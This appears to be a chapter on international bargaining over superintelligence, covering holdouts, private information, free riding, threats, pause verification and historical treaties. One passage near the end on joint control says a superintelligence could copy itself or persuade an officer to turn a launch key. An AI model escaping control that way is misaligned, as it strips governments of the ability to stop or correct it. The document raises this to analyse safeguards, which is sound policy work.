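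A deal over superintelligence could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose objecting countries accept a refuge for their own citizens and, in exchange, agree to ignore how a builder's government uses superintelligence against a minority at home. Each party might prefer this to the default, and Nash's formula would divide the gain between them, but the deal would still be rotten by Margalit's definition. The victims might also be digital minds. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that people could design digital minds that serve willingly and never complain, even though their servitude might still be wrong. Margalit's definition does not cover digital minds because he bases morality on membership of the human species, but someone who thought they mattered could extend it.

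Margalit replies to those who would reject all compromise that very few compromises are rotten. He thinks political compromises are mostly good, and that people may accept even shabby ones for the sake of peace. In his book, as quoted in The New York Review of Books, he writes that "Peace can be justified without being just." An agreement that pays objectors too little, or exposes them to more danger than they would like, may be unfair or reckless without creating a regime of cruelty. Margalit's definition of a rotten compromise covers agreements that establish such a regime, but it does not settle how large a risk of one the parties may take.

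The prohibition is also ambiguous in several ways, according to a review in Commonweal, because Margalit does not regard all inhuman regimes as equally bad. He sees Hitler's regime as an attack on morality itself and Stalin's as something less, and this affects how he judges a deal with each. He condemns the Munich agreement of 1938 mainly because Britain and France signed it with Hitler, whereas he condemns the compromise on slavery because of its terms. A negotiator would have to consider both who would control the superintelligence and what the agreement would let them do with it.

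When asked about nuclear-armed dictatorships, Margalit said that a deal with an inhuman regime might be permissible if the alternative was a threat that left every option much worse than before. An objector to superintelligence is in a similar position if the builder will go ahead regardless. Refusing a bad deal may then protect nobody, while signing may at least delay or limit the project.

The American founders could have said the same, because slavery would have continued in the South without the Constitution. But they also made the free states help enforce it. Moral objectors could compromise without agreeing to give that kind of help. They might sign a treaty that slows or restricts a project they think is wrong, keep the right to condemn it in public, and refuse any clause that required them to silence its critics or send back engineers who had fled from it.

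## Exaggerated objections, holdouts and threats

Once a builder offers money or concessions for consent, even countries with no strong view have a reason to object, and those that object have a reason to overstate their losses. The objector usually knows much more than anyone else about how much it would lose from a project, although in most of the examples so far, both sides know this.

Suppose a project is worth 60 to the builder, and each of ten nations has a veto. The project would cost them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, or 50 in total. If the builder paid each nation its true cost, 10 would be left over, enough to make all eleven parties better off. But the builder knows only that each cost is between 0 and 10, so it has to ask. If the others answer honestly, a nation whose cost is 5 could claim 10 and still get a deal, because the bill would rise only to 55. But if all ten nations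 reason this way and claim 10, the bill comes to 100, and the builder abandons a project that could have benefited everyone.

Even small exaggerations can together prevent a deal. If each nation claimed 1 more than its true cost, together they would take the whole surplus, and if each claimed 2 more, there would be no deal. A nation keeps everything it gains by exaggerating, but shares the loss with the others if the deal fails.

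A nation can also ask for too much without lying. Everyone may know its cost is 5, but if the other nine have already settled for their true costs, 45 in all, the builder would still rather pay it 14 than lose the project. Every nation therefore wants to sign last. A party that withholds its consent to get a larger payment is called a holdout. In 2022 President Erdoğan of Turkey publicly objected to Finland and Sweden joining NATO, which admits a new member only if every existing member consents. Expert observers interpreted this as an attempt to extract concessions from the United States and other members, according to *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023).

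### What two parties can lose by keeping secrets

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that even two parties may fail to make a worthwhile deal. In their model, a seller owns an object that a buyer wants. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but only the range and probabilities of its value to the other. The two values are statistically independent. Both parties care only about their average gain, either can walk away, and no outsider contributes money. If the two ranges overlap, no method of bargaining can guarantee a trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

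A seller can get a better price by overstating what the object is worth to them, and a buyer can by understating it. To make honesty worthwhile for both, a procedure would have to give them rewards that total more than the gains from the trade.

In a deal over superintelligence, the builder is buying the objector's consent. Suppose consent is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the builder, and equally likely to cost the objector anything from 0 to 100. Each names a price at the same moment, and if the builder's is higher, they settle halfway between the two. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite describe, the objector asks for two thirds of its true cost plus 25, and the builder offers two thirds of its true value plus about 8. If the cost is 45 and the value is 60, the objector asks for 55 and the builder offers about 48, so they make no deal and lose a surplus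 of 15. If the cost is 30 and the value is still 60, the objector asks for 45 and they agree on about 47.

With these strategies, the parties reach a deal only when the builder's value exceeds the objector's cost by at least 25. They miss 44 per cent of the worthwhile deals but lose only about 16 per cent of the possible gain, because the missed deals are the least valuable. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other voluntary procedure does better on average in this example. An outside subsidy could make every worthwhile deal possible, but it would have to be at least as large as the expected gain from trade.

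For two powers such as the United States and China, private information is therefore a serious problem but need not prevent a deal. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that private information destroys at most half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. The parties can avoid the loss if both are sure a deal is worthwhile. For example, if everyone knows that consent is worth at least 60 to the builder and costs the objector at most 40, they can agree on a price of 50 without revealing anything more.

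The theorem's assumptions also fit superintelligence imperfectly. A builder's private test results may be strong evidence about the danger to the objector, so the two parties' values may not be independent, and the objector may not know its own. Myerson and Satterthwaite also assume that an extra dollar is worth the same to a party however rich it is. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops that assumption and finds cases in which the parties can make every worthwhile trade. Payments for restraint could be large enough for this to matter, since a government that had just received a trillion dollars might value the next billion less.

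### Nearly two hundred vetoes

The problem gets much worse with more parties. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied a yes-or-no decision that everyone must approve. Each party privately knows how much it would gain or lose from approval, and these amounts are independent. Under mild further conditions, the probability that the parties approve a worthwhile proposal falls towards zero as their number grows, and this can happen even when everyone knows that approval is efficient.

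Suppose 200 countries are considering a reform from which 150 would gain 1 unit each and 50 would lose 1 unit each. The winners could fully compensate the losers by paying a third of a unit each, and would still be two thirds of a unit ahead. But a winner that pretended to be a loser would receive 1 unit in compensation on top of its gain. In a small group it might hesitate, because a false claim could block the reform. Among 200 countries, one more false claim would hardly affect whether the reform passes, so every winner has reason to lie. Only a payment that is the same for everyone would remove that reason. It would have to be at least 1 unit to satisfy the real losers, and if all 200 countries received it, none would be left to fund it.

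This happens quickly in the ten-nation example. Suppose each nation's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and the builder stops asking about costs and offers every nation 6, the most it can afford to pay each one.

| Nations with a veto | Value of the project to the builder | Chance that the project is worth more than it costs the nations | Chance that every nation accepts 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
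| 2 | 12 | 68% | 36% |
| 10 | 60 | 86% | 0.6% |
| 200 | 1,200 | Almost 100% | Practically zero |

Adding nations makes the project more certain to be worthwhile but less likely to win everyone's consent. A cleverer scheme could do better than a flat offer, but it would still be subject to Mailath and Postlewaite's result. In an example from *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (Lehrer and Neeman, 2000), the upper limit on the chance of agreement is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parties, so a hundred times as many parties cuts it to a tenth.

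Lehrer and Neeman give American oilfields as a real example. Several landowners often own the land above one oilfield, and almost everyone agreed that they would get more out of it by running it as a single unit than by racing each other to pump. Yet in 1975, more than a century after the first discovery of oil in the United States, as many as 60 per cent of the fields in Oklahoma and 80 per cent of those in Texas were still not fully under joint operation.

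The parties might be able to detect lies by comparing their answers. If superintelligence is equally dangerous everywhere, countries' losses should be similar, and one that claimed far more than the rest would stand out. Lehrer and Neeman describe an extreme case in which either everybody gains or everybody loses. In that case, a rule that fined all the parties whenever their answers disagreed would keep them honest. But sovereign states are unlikely to accept fines for what other states say, and without fines the method is much less effective. In *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, Pesendorfer (1998) considered people deciding whether to let a polluting plant operate. He found that when nobody could make them pay, the limits on what they could achieve were similar whether or not their losses were related.

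Lehrer and Neeman conclude that voluntary bargaining in a large group either changes almost nothing or ends up coercing some members. A worldwide deal is therefore unlikely to work if it gives every state a veto and pays each one what it claims to lose.

### Leaving restraint to others

Countries exaggerate their fears when they expect to receive money and play them down when they expect to pay it. If objectors had to pay a builder to hold back, each might leave the others to pay, as governments did with Ecuador's oil. A country can also keep its own AI programme while benefiting from the safety that other countries' restraint provides. Economists call this free riding and have studied it most closely in treaties on pollution.

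Suppose that each of ten countries would give up 5 by restraining itself, and that its restraint would be worth 2 to each of the ten, itself included. No country would do it alone, since it would lose 3. If all ten did it under a treaty, each would receive 20 and give up 5, for a gain of 15. But any one of them could drop out and gain 18. More would follow until only three were left, each gaining 1, while the seven outsiders gained 6 each. None of the three would leave, because restraint would no longer be worthwhile for the other two and the treaty would collapse.

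In *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) found the same pattern in a more general model. Some groups of countries gain by cooperating and have no member that wants to leave, but these groups tend to include only a fraction of the countries negotiating. A 1994 paper by Scott Barrett, an early work in the field that Finus (2008) reviews, adds that many countries will sign only when they have little to gain from cooperating. If each country's restraint in the example were worth 0.6 to each of the ten countries instead of 2, a treaty would need nine members to be worthwhile. Nine would sign, but each would gain only 0.4.

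Side payments can enlarge the group if its three members promise to stay whatever happens. They could then pay each of the seven outsiders slightly more than 3, the amount a country would gain by dropping out of a full treaty. All ten would restrain themselves, and the three would each gain almost 8 after making the payments, instead of 1. Carraro and Siniscalco likewise found that transfers could in some cases bring in every country, but that expanding the group requires some form of commitment.

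The countries that made this promise would do worse than those they paid, which would gain a little over 18, and each country that made it would be better off breaking it. In Petrakis and Xepapadeas, *Environmental Consciousness and Moral Hazard in International Agreements to Protect the Environment*, the countries that care most about the environment are the ones that can make such a promise. With superintelligence, those might be the countries most afraid of it. Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, considers the result almost trivial because it assumes that some countries will ignore their incentive to free ride. He adds that where treaties do provide for transfers, payments are far behind schedule.

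Payments may even discourage countries from acting by themselves. Hoel and Schneider (1997), in *Incentives to participate in an international environmental agreement*, assume that a country suffers some loss, such as damage to its reputation, if it stays outside a treaty. If that loss is 4 in the ten-country example, staying out of a full treaty is worth 14, one less than joining, so the country joins. But if the members are willing to pay an outsider 5 to restrain itself, staying out is worth 16, so the country stays out to collect the payment. Hoel and Schneider find that if this effect is strong enough, total emissions can be higher with side payments than without them.

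Each country that cuts its emissions helps a little, but if a single country builds a dangerous superintelligence, everyone else's restraint may achieve nothing. Carraro argues in *Beyond Kyoto* that the best outcome to expect on climate is several regional agreements. Those could help with emissions, but they would be little use against superintelligence if one region kept building it.

This also changes who can free ride. A country that could build superintelligence knows that the deal will probably fail unless it joins, so it cannot count on others to keep it safe, but it can hold out for more money. Countries that could never build superintelligence can free ride by letting others pay for the builders' restraint.

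### Threats

A country might also start a project just to be paid to stop. Suppose a superintelligence programme would cost a government 10 and be worth only 4 to it. The government would not build it if nobody could pay it to stop. But if its neighbours expect to lose 30, they might pay 20, and a convincing start may cost only 2. Ord recognises the same danger in moral trade, where someone who sees nothing wrong with meat might start eating it in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. He thinks people would stop making such offers if they came to believe that the offers did more harm than good.

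Existing builders are similarly tempted to raise the chance that they would build without a deal. In the earlier example with an uncertain default, no payment was due when that chance was 50 per cent, but the objector had to pay 36 when it was 90 per cent. A builder that could raise the chance from 50 to 90 per cent by spending less than 36 on chips would profit even if it never switched them on. Counterfactual trust is a problem here too, because nobody could tell how many of the chips the builder would have bought anyway.

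Someone who turns down an offer is normally no worse off than if nobody had made it, whereas a threat can leave its target worse off whether he gives in or refuses. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, in the Forethought essay on trades over the universe, imagine that Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice does not. Alice tells Bob that she will mistreat a great many animals unless he gives her resources for purposes he thinks worthless. Whether he agrees or refuses, Bob will probably think the world worse than if Alice had never existed.

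This test is harder to apply to a builder that sincerely wants superintelligence. The objector that paid such a builder 45 for staged development ended up at −65, and it too would have been better off if the builder had never existed. But that builder gave up a faster project it wanted, whereas Alice gives up nothing she values. A practical test is whether the builder would go ahead if it knew nobody would ever pay it to stop.

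Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even rare threats could cancel the gains from moral trade if people sometimes carried them out. On some moral views, bad things count for much more than good things, and on others there is a limit to how good the future can be but not to how bad. Terrible things may also take fewer resources to produce than good things of equal importance. Suppose that 99 per cent of resources go to uses that people value and 1 per cent to carrying out threats. If a unit spent on threats does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent well does good, the harm outweighs the good by 100 to 99.

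Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out, because people who refuse to make them may lose most of what they have to people who do. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that everyone would agree to a law against threats or that it would last, though they admit they have not studied the subject closely. Little has been published about it, partly because researchers worry that spreading knowledge of threats will encourage people to make them.

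Their argument concerns a distant future in which groups with different values divide the universe, but it seems at least as worrying when applied to the decision to build superintelligence. A government that carried out its threat would be building a dangerous system it didn't particularly want, and even one such case might cause the catastrophe the deal was supposed to prevent.

### What the remedies cost

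Payments can be based on facts that outsiders can check, such as a country's population, income or number of advanced chips, instead of the losses it claims. No country then gains by exaggerating, but the formula will underpay some countries and overpay others. Suppose that in the ten-nation example a formula could estimate each nation's cost to within 1. To be sure of everyone's consent, the builder would have to pay each nation 1 more than the estimate. The total would be about 60, which is the whole value of the project. If the estimates could be wrong by 2, the total would be about 70. A formula also cannot measure how strongly people object on principle, and countries may change the facts to qualify for more. The ozone fund's cut-off date for new factories helped guard against such changes.

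Treaties often deal with free riding through a minimum-participation clause, which delays the agreement until enough countries have joined. If the treaty in the ten-country example required all ten to join, each country would gain 15 by joining and nothing by refusing, so none could free ride. But the clause would also give every country a veto. The last to sign could demand almost all of the 135 that the other nine stood to gain. The nine would be unlikely to agree, since they could drop the clause and still gain 13 each without the last country, but they might accept a smaller demand. For the same reason, a country that wanted to free ride might stay out, expecting the others to drop the clause and go ahead.

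The Kyoto Protocol on climate change shows both the use and the danger of letting a treaty take effect once enough countries have ratified it. The protocol required ratification by at least 55 countries, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States withdrew in 2001, the rest could not reach that share without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. A superintelligence treaty could likewise take effect once countries with, say, 95 per cent of the world's advanced chips had joined. The United States and China would then have a veto, as they already do in practice, but the many countries with hardly any chips would not.

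Another way to weaken holdouts is to stop requiring unanimity. In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, several parties divide a fixed sum, and before each round any of them can vow to reject any share below a certain size. The vows sometimes fail, as when a government cites new evidence as an excuse to back down. Under unanimity, these vows can cause long delays, which get worse with more parties. If the consent of all but one is enough, the delays disappear, because the others can leave out anyone who demands too much.

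If a builder doesn't need every nation's consent, the nations that are outvoted can end up worse off. Suppose the builder in the ten-nation example needs only six votes and offers every nation 5.5, for a total of 55. The six nations with costs of 5 or less accept, and the builder keeps 5. Nobody has a reason to lie, because the offer doesn't depend on what they claim. But the project goes ahead even though the other four receive between 0.5 and 3.5 less than it costs them. Without a rule that every nation must receive the payment, the builder would buy only the cheapest votes, and the nations with the most to lose could get nothing, much as in an ordinary vote.

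Unanimity can also lead to better proposals, an advantage that Miettinen and Vanberg's model does not capture because it fixes the size of the prize. In *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals*, Bond and Eraslan (2007) find that unanimity makes the voters better off in many circumstances when the proposer can adjust the proposal to the voting rule, a possibility that earlier criticisms of unanimity left out. A builder that needed all ten votes might therefore offer a safer project, or more money, than one that needed six.

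Governments could also bargain in regional groups. Lehrer and Neeman suggest that large groups' trouble gathering honest information is a reason to rely on smaller ones, which may explain the success of representative democracy. Ten blocs would be easier to satisfy than 200 states. Each bloc would still need to find out what its members stood to lose, and a member whose fears differed from its neighbours' might do badly.

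Governments could deter threats by agreeing never to pay anyone to stop a project that began after a certain date. The rule would work only if they kept to it when paying looked cheaper. Suppose a new programme threatens them with a loss of 30 and its owner would stop for 20. If they refuse and the owner goes ahead, they lose 10 more than if they had paid, but refusing is still the better policy if paying would encourage even one more government to try the same thing. With superintelligence, however, there may not be a next time, so the rule would need support from other measures, such as cutting off the newcomer's supply of chips. The rule would also be unfair to a country that started late for sincere reasons, which would have to stop without payment while earlier builders were paid to stop.

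### People who cannot bargain

All these remedies assume that everyone who stands to lose is represented in the bargaining. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that groups subjected to discrimination and cruelty won better treatment partly by protesting, striking and persuading others. People slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens cannot do any of these things, nor could the uncomplaining digital minds that Moorhouse and MacAskill warn about.

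Future generations are the largest group of people in this position. Suppose the builder's project, worth 60, would cause losses of 50 to the ten nations and 30 to people not yet born. The total loss would exceed the gain by 20, but the builder would have to pay only 50, so the deal would still look worthwhile to everyone who signed it. Living people could spend all of the compensation. Governments that care about future generations may ask for more, but they will be tempted to spend that too.

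Future people might also lose from a deal to stop. Superintelligence might have cured diseases they will suffer from, but they cannot pay the builder to continue. Nobody can ask them what risk they would accept. Whether they exist at all may depend on the decision, and people who are never born because of a catastrophe cannot object to the terms of the deal.

A government could appoint someone to speak for people who cannot bargain for themselves. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can advise public bodies and review their decisions but cannot veto them. In talks over superintelligence, the other parties could ignore such an adviser. A representative with a veto would be harder to ignore but would be one more party that could hold out, and nobody could check whether the people represented would have refused.

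Negotiators could instead rule out terms that later generations could not reverse. This would leave some of the choice to those generations, and nobody would have to guess how much compensation they would want. But building superintelligence may itself be irreversible, in which case a strict version of the rule would ban it.

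## Whether the promises would be kept

An objector consents before the builder goes ahead, but most of its compensation might come years later. By then the builder may have superintelligence and need nobody's consent. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have the power and the incentive to break it.

### A deal that both sides know will be rewritten

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, gives the standard account of why governments fight instead of reaching a settlement. War is destructive, so two governments that fight could both have done better by agreeing beforehand to divide what was in dispute according to their chances of winning. They sometimes fail to agree because each hides its strength. Fearon showed that they may also fail when neither hides anything, because they cannot trust each other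 to keep the agreement later. Robert Powell developed this second explanation in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), which traces the failure to large, rapid shifts in power.

Suppose two states share land that yields 100 a year for ten years. If they fight now, each has an even chance of taking everything and loses 20 in the fighting, so war is worth 480 to each. A peaceful equal split is worth 500. But after the first year, one state will become strong enough to take all the land with almost no losses. Whatever it promises now, it will have no reason to share later. The most it can hand over while the other can still resist is the first year's 100, which is less than 480, so the weaker state fights. The stronger state would gladly bind itself to the equal split if it could, since it would lose 20 in a war too.

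A slower shift makes peace possible. If the weaker state's chance of winning fell by only five percentage points a year, the stronger state could give it 95 in the first year, 85 in the second, 75 in the third and so on, and the weaker state would never do better by fighting. Developing AI in small steps might therefore help the parties keep their promises as well as make the technology safer, whereas a sudden leap to superintelligence would make both less likely.

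In the earlier example where the default was never to build, staged development left the objector 20 worse off, and the builder paid it 45. If the whole 45 is due after superintelligence exists, the objector should consent only if it thinks the chance of being paid is at least 44 per cent. The builder could promise more, up to its entire gain of 70, but an objector that put the chance of payment below 29 per cent would still refuse.

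Great wealth would also make a fixed debt easier to pay. An economy that grew by 85 per cent a year, as in Plan A's story, would be about 22 times as large after five years. A sum that looked enormous when the parties signed might then be too small to be worth disputing. A percentage share would be no easier to pay, because it would grow with the builder's income. An objector that doubts the builder will keep its promise might therefore prefer a smaller fixed sum to a share that would be worth more if paid.

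### What a leading state could do to show restraint

Besides failing to pay, a leading state might break a promise not to use powerful AI to threaten its rivals' survival. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could make such a promise credible to rivals. They doubt that AI could give one country lasting dominance, but a rival that expected such dominance might attack first, as the weaker state does in the example above.

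Patell and Guest identify two reasons a country might break its promise. A penalty that looks severe today may do little to deter a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The country's intentions may also change, even if today's government is sincere, because new leaders take office or the same leaders become more ambitious once they have the power.

Sacrifices meant to show good faith do little to make a promise credible. Suppose an aggressive American government would gain 500 from dominating a rival and a restrained one would gain nothing, while either would lose 100 if the rival launched a preventive attack. A restrained government would give up 50 to prevent the attack. So would an aggressive one, because it could still gain the 500 later, so the rival learns nothing from the sacrifice. A penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its word could work, but it would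 have to exceed 500. Patell and Guest doubt that a damaged reputation would do that much harm. American voters might not punish a broken promise that benefited them, and foreign governments might have no way to punish a country that no longer needed them.

They suggest that the United States could soon write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and limit how much it hides from Congress about weapons that AI helped to design. Congress could also demand more say over the use of force, but it would have to draft the law carefully. One earlier bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered a strike by AI-designed weapons that involved no soldiers and was over in hours. New rules for such weapons could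 also alarm rivals, who might infer that the United States was about to have them.

Patell and Guest think these steps would probably not reassure rivals who were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to use it. They are more hopeful about rivals who are unsure, because a little reassurance might be enough to prevent an attack, and it would need to last only until the rivals caught up.

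A builder gains much less by withholding money from an objector than by dominating a rival, so a smaller penalty could be enough to make it pay. But if the objector is a small country, it can't threaten a preventive attack, so the builder has less reason to reassure it.

### When self-interest is enough

A promise to pause needs less enforcement if the country that makes it would lose by breaking it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* examines when this is true for two states that can each race or pause. In its model, a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, while a state that pauses to make its system safe and still wins has none. The model sets the value of a safe victory at 1 and measures the cost of losing control, C, on the same scale.

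By the paper's formulas, if the loser gets nothing, two equally capable states that are moderately uncertain about what it takes to build superintelligence will both race when C is below about 0.76. When C is above about 2.17, both will pause whatever the other does. Between those values, each will pause only if it expects the other to. If the loser received 30 per cent of the value of a safe victory, the thresholds would fall to about 0.23 and 1.22. Benefit sharing could therefore make rivals more willing to pause, but only if both believed that the winner would share.

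The formulas also show where a side payment could help. Suppose one state is ahead, with a 73 per cent chance of winning if both pause, and C is 1.2. The leader would pause whatever the laggard did, but the laggard would do slightly better by racing. If the laggard paused too, it would be only about 0.02 worse off and the leader would be about 0.25 better off, so a small payment could bring about a joint pause.

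In the model, each state makes a single choice and cannot cheat. The paper, a preprint, argues that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because fear of losing control has grown since 2023. It cites open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. These show that people are worried, but not that governments fear a catastrophe more than losing to a rival.

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that make no payments to each other. Each can see what the other is doing and change speed at any time, so it can respond to a rival's racing by racing too. In an example using the earlier figures for profits and safety research, a firm's own development adds 14 percentage points to its yearly profit growth and its rival's development subtracts 4. If both start level with safety, they cannot sustain restraint when the yearly risk is below 5 per cent. Between 5 and 7 per cent, they may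 settle into either racing or pacing. Above 7 per cent, they cannot keep racing permanently, because a firm would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never did.

Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm can gain a lead before its rival notices. With the same numbers and a yearly risk of 6 per cent, the two firms could keep pacing even if each saw the other's progress about six and a half years late. At a risk of 5.2 per cent, the delay could be only about a year. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay by placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but a firm that maximises profit is a poor model for a government that fears military defeat.

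### How long a pause can hold

Gan asks how long two countries could keep a promise to pause when either might secretly resume. The follower starts six months behind the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it progresses mostly by learning what the leader has already done, and this helps less as the gap closes.

Both countries keep acquiring chips during the pause, and computing power doubles every six months. The later the follower cheats, the more computing power it starts with and the faster it catches up, even though the visible gap between the two countries' systems has not changed. The leader therefore has less time to discover the cheating and restart its own programme as the pause goes on.

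Gan gives each country a value of 2.5 for cooperating, 1 for racing and 3.2 for cheating without being caught in time. A country caught in time gets only 1, the same as for racing, so a 32 per cent chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating. As the available time shrinks, inspectors have to work harder to maintain that chance, and both countries pay for the inspections. Once inspections cost each country more than 1.5, its gain from cooperating rather than racing, neither will agree to continue.

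| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Detection rate needed per month | Value of cooperating after inspection costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 3.2% | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 4.5% | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 5.4% | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 6.7% | 0.70 |

In Gan's model, cooperation is worth more than racing until month 18.9. If inspectors also verify that the follower does as much safety research as the leader, cooperation becomes less dangerous and more valuable, and lasts until month 25.5. If inspections instead cost half as much, cooperation lasts through month 31.8. The model stops there because anyone who cheated later would have too little time to catch up before the pause is due to end at month 36. Cooperation does not break down then. If inspections cost twice as much as Gan assumes, the pause never begins.

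These dates depend on values that Gan chose, not on estimates of what governments want, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values given to survival and strategic control. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the first date would fall to month 10.9. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, too little time for any agreement at the assumed inspection cost. The model is therefore better evidence that a pause can become harder to maintain than it is for any particular date. Plan A's five-year pause would follow years of building data centres, so it would depend heavily on cheap inspections. Capping the growth of computing power would delay these dates, but it would require a larger concession from the builders.

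The deterrence in Gan's model also depends on governments calculating correctly. If a government cheated anyway, it would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country would pay. An objector that fears a single successful violation could reasonably find this deterrence inadequate.

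Greater danger does not always make the promise more likely to be kept. Gan also tries the risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. At that risk, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather stay paused than restart the race, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. Safety research during the pause eventually makes the threat believable, but the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

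### What North Korea and Ukraine were promised

In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium programme under international inspection and eventually dismantle it. The United States promised to arrange for North Korea to receive two modern power reactors, with a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. It also promised to move towards normal relations and to give formal assurances that it would not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against North Korea.

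The plutonium freeze held for eight years. The oil often arrived late, and builders did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002. Republicans, many of whom disliked the agreement, had won control of Congress within weeks of its signing. North Korea secretly sought equipment to enrich uranium, which offered another route to a bomb. After American officials confronted it in October 2002, the United States and its partners stopped the oil. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, restarted its reactor and, in 2006, tested a nuclear weapon.

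People who dealt with North Korea disagree about why the agreement failed. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, thought North Korea had never intended to give up nuclear weapons. In his memoir, *Surrender Is Not an Option* (2007), he describes the uranium intelligence as what he had been looking for to destroy the agreement. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, argues in *Hinge Points* (2023) that Washington was gravely mistaken to give up the freeze on plutonium, which was the more immediate danger. North Korea may have planned to cheat from the start, or it may have wanted insurance because it saw the United States falling behind on its promises.

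Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union collapsed, though Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia. In return Russia supplied fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations and wrote off energy debts, and the United States gave money for dismantling. Russia delivered the fuel as Ukraine shipped the warheads, and the last warheads were gone by June 1996.

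In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. The memorandum provided for consultations if questions arose about these commitments, but did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions on Russia and gave Ukraine weapons, but did not send troops to fight.

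The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent. He later blamed NATO's expansion for Russia's aggression, while Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Moscow, blamed Vladimir Putin's choices. Historians also disagree about what Ukraine gave up. Mariana Budjeryn's *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022) describes the obstacles Ukraine would have faced in getting a usable arsenal, including the missing launch controls, the expense and the threat of isolation.

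Ukraine's exchange of warheads for fuel and money was completed within a few years, but the promise to respect its borders had no end date and lasted less than twenty years. Ukraine could not recover its warheads, whereas North Korea kept its reactor and engineers and restarted within months. A builder that pauses would be more like North Korea, while an objector that consents to superintelligence would be more like Ukraine, because it could not use its veto again once the system existed. The objector therefore needs better security for what the builder owes it.

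### Early payment and small steps

The simplest safeguard is for the builder to pay the objector before going ahead. In the example, a payment of 20 on signing would cover the objector's whole loss. Even if the builder never paid the other 25, the objector would be no worse off than if it had refused.

Paying objectors early moves the risk to the builder. A new government in the objecting country might keep the money and oppose the project, or demand more once the builder had spent billions on data centres. The builder would also have to raise the money before it had any income from superintelligence. When an objector pays a builder to pause, the objector bears the risk of paying early, so it should pay for each month of restraint after inspectors have confirmed it.

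The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that two parties who do not trust each other can divide an exchange into many small contributions, so that each risks little in testing the other's good faith. The 45 could be paid in nine installments of 5, each due before the next stage of development. A builder that missed one would save 5 but lose permission for the later stages.

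This works until the last stage, when the builder has no further permission to lose. If that stage produces superintelligence, it may also be worth more than all the earlier stages combined. The objector should therefore receive everything it is owed before the builder takes that step. Anything the builder gives voluntarily can come afterwards, but the objector should not count on it.

### Deposits and joint control

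The parties could ask a third country to hold something valuable that the builder would lose if it broke the deal. Patell and Guest suggest AI chips, because the United States could use them over the internet while they stayed abroad. The host country would seize or destroy them if the United States broke the deal.

The deposit would have to stay abroad as long as the promise lasted, or the United States could wait for its return and then break the deal. It would also have to remain valuable in a world that AI had made much richer, so Patell and Guest suggest adding chips over time, or depositing historical artefacts, which AI could not make more plentiful. A country with superintelligence might take the deposit back by force, but it would have to do so before the host could destroy it. A deposit should be more useful for securing a payment than for preventing conquest, because to guarantee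 a debt of 45, it need only be worth more than 45 to the builder when the debt falls due.

Joint control would let an objector stop the system, not just punish its owner. The Thor nuclear missiles that the United States supplied to Britain from 1958 could be launched only after a British and an American officer had each turned a key. Certain uses of a superintelligence could likewise require authorisation from several governments. MacAskill's draft has a similar proposal, which would give the founders of an international project access to switches for its data centres.

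Joint control would be harder with a superintelligence than with a missile, because a superintelligence could copy itself or persuade an officer to turn the key. The governments would have to control every copy, and one of them might secretly train another system. Any government with a key could also block the others, and so demand payment whenever they urgently needed to act. Joint control protects only the countries that hold keys, and they could agree to stop paying everyone else.

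### Terms built into hardware

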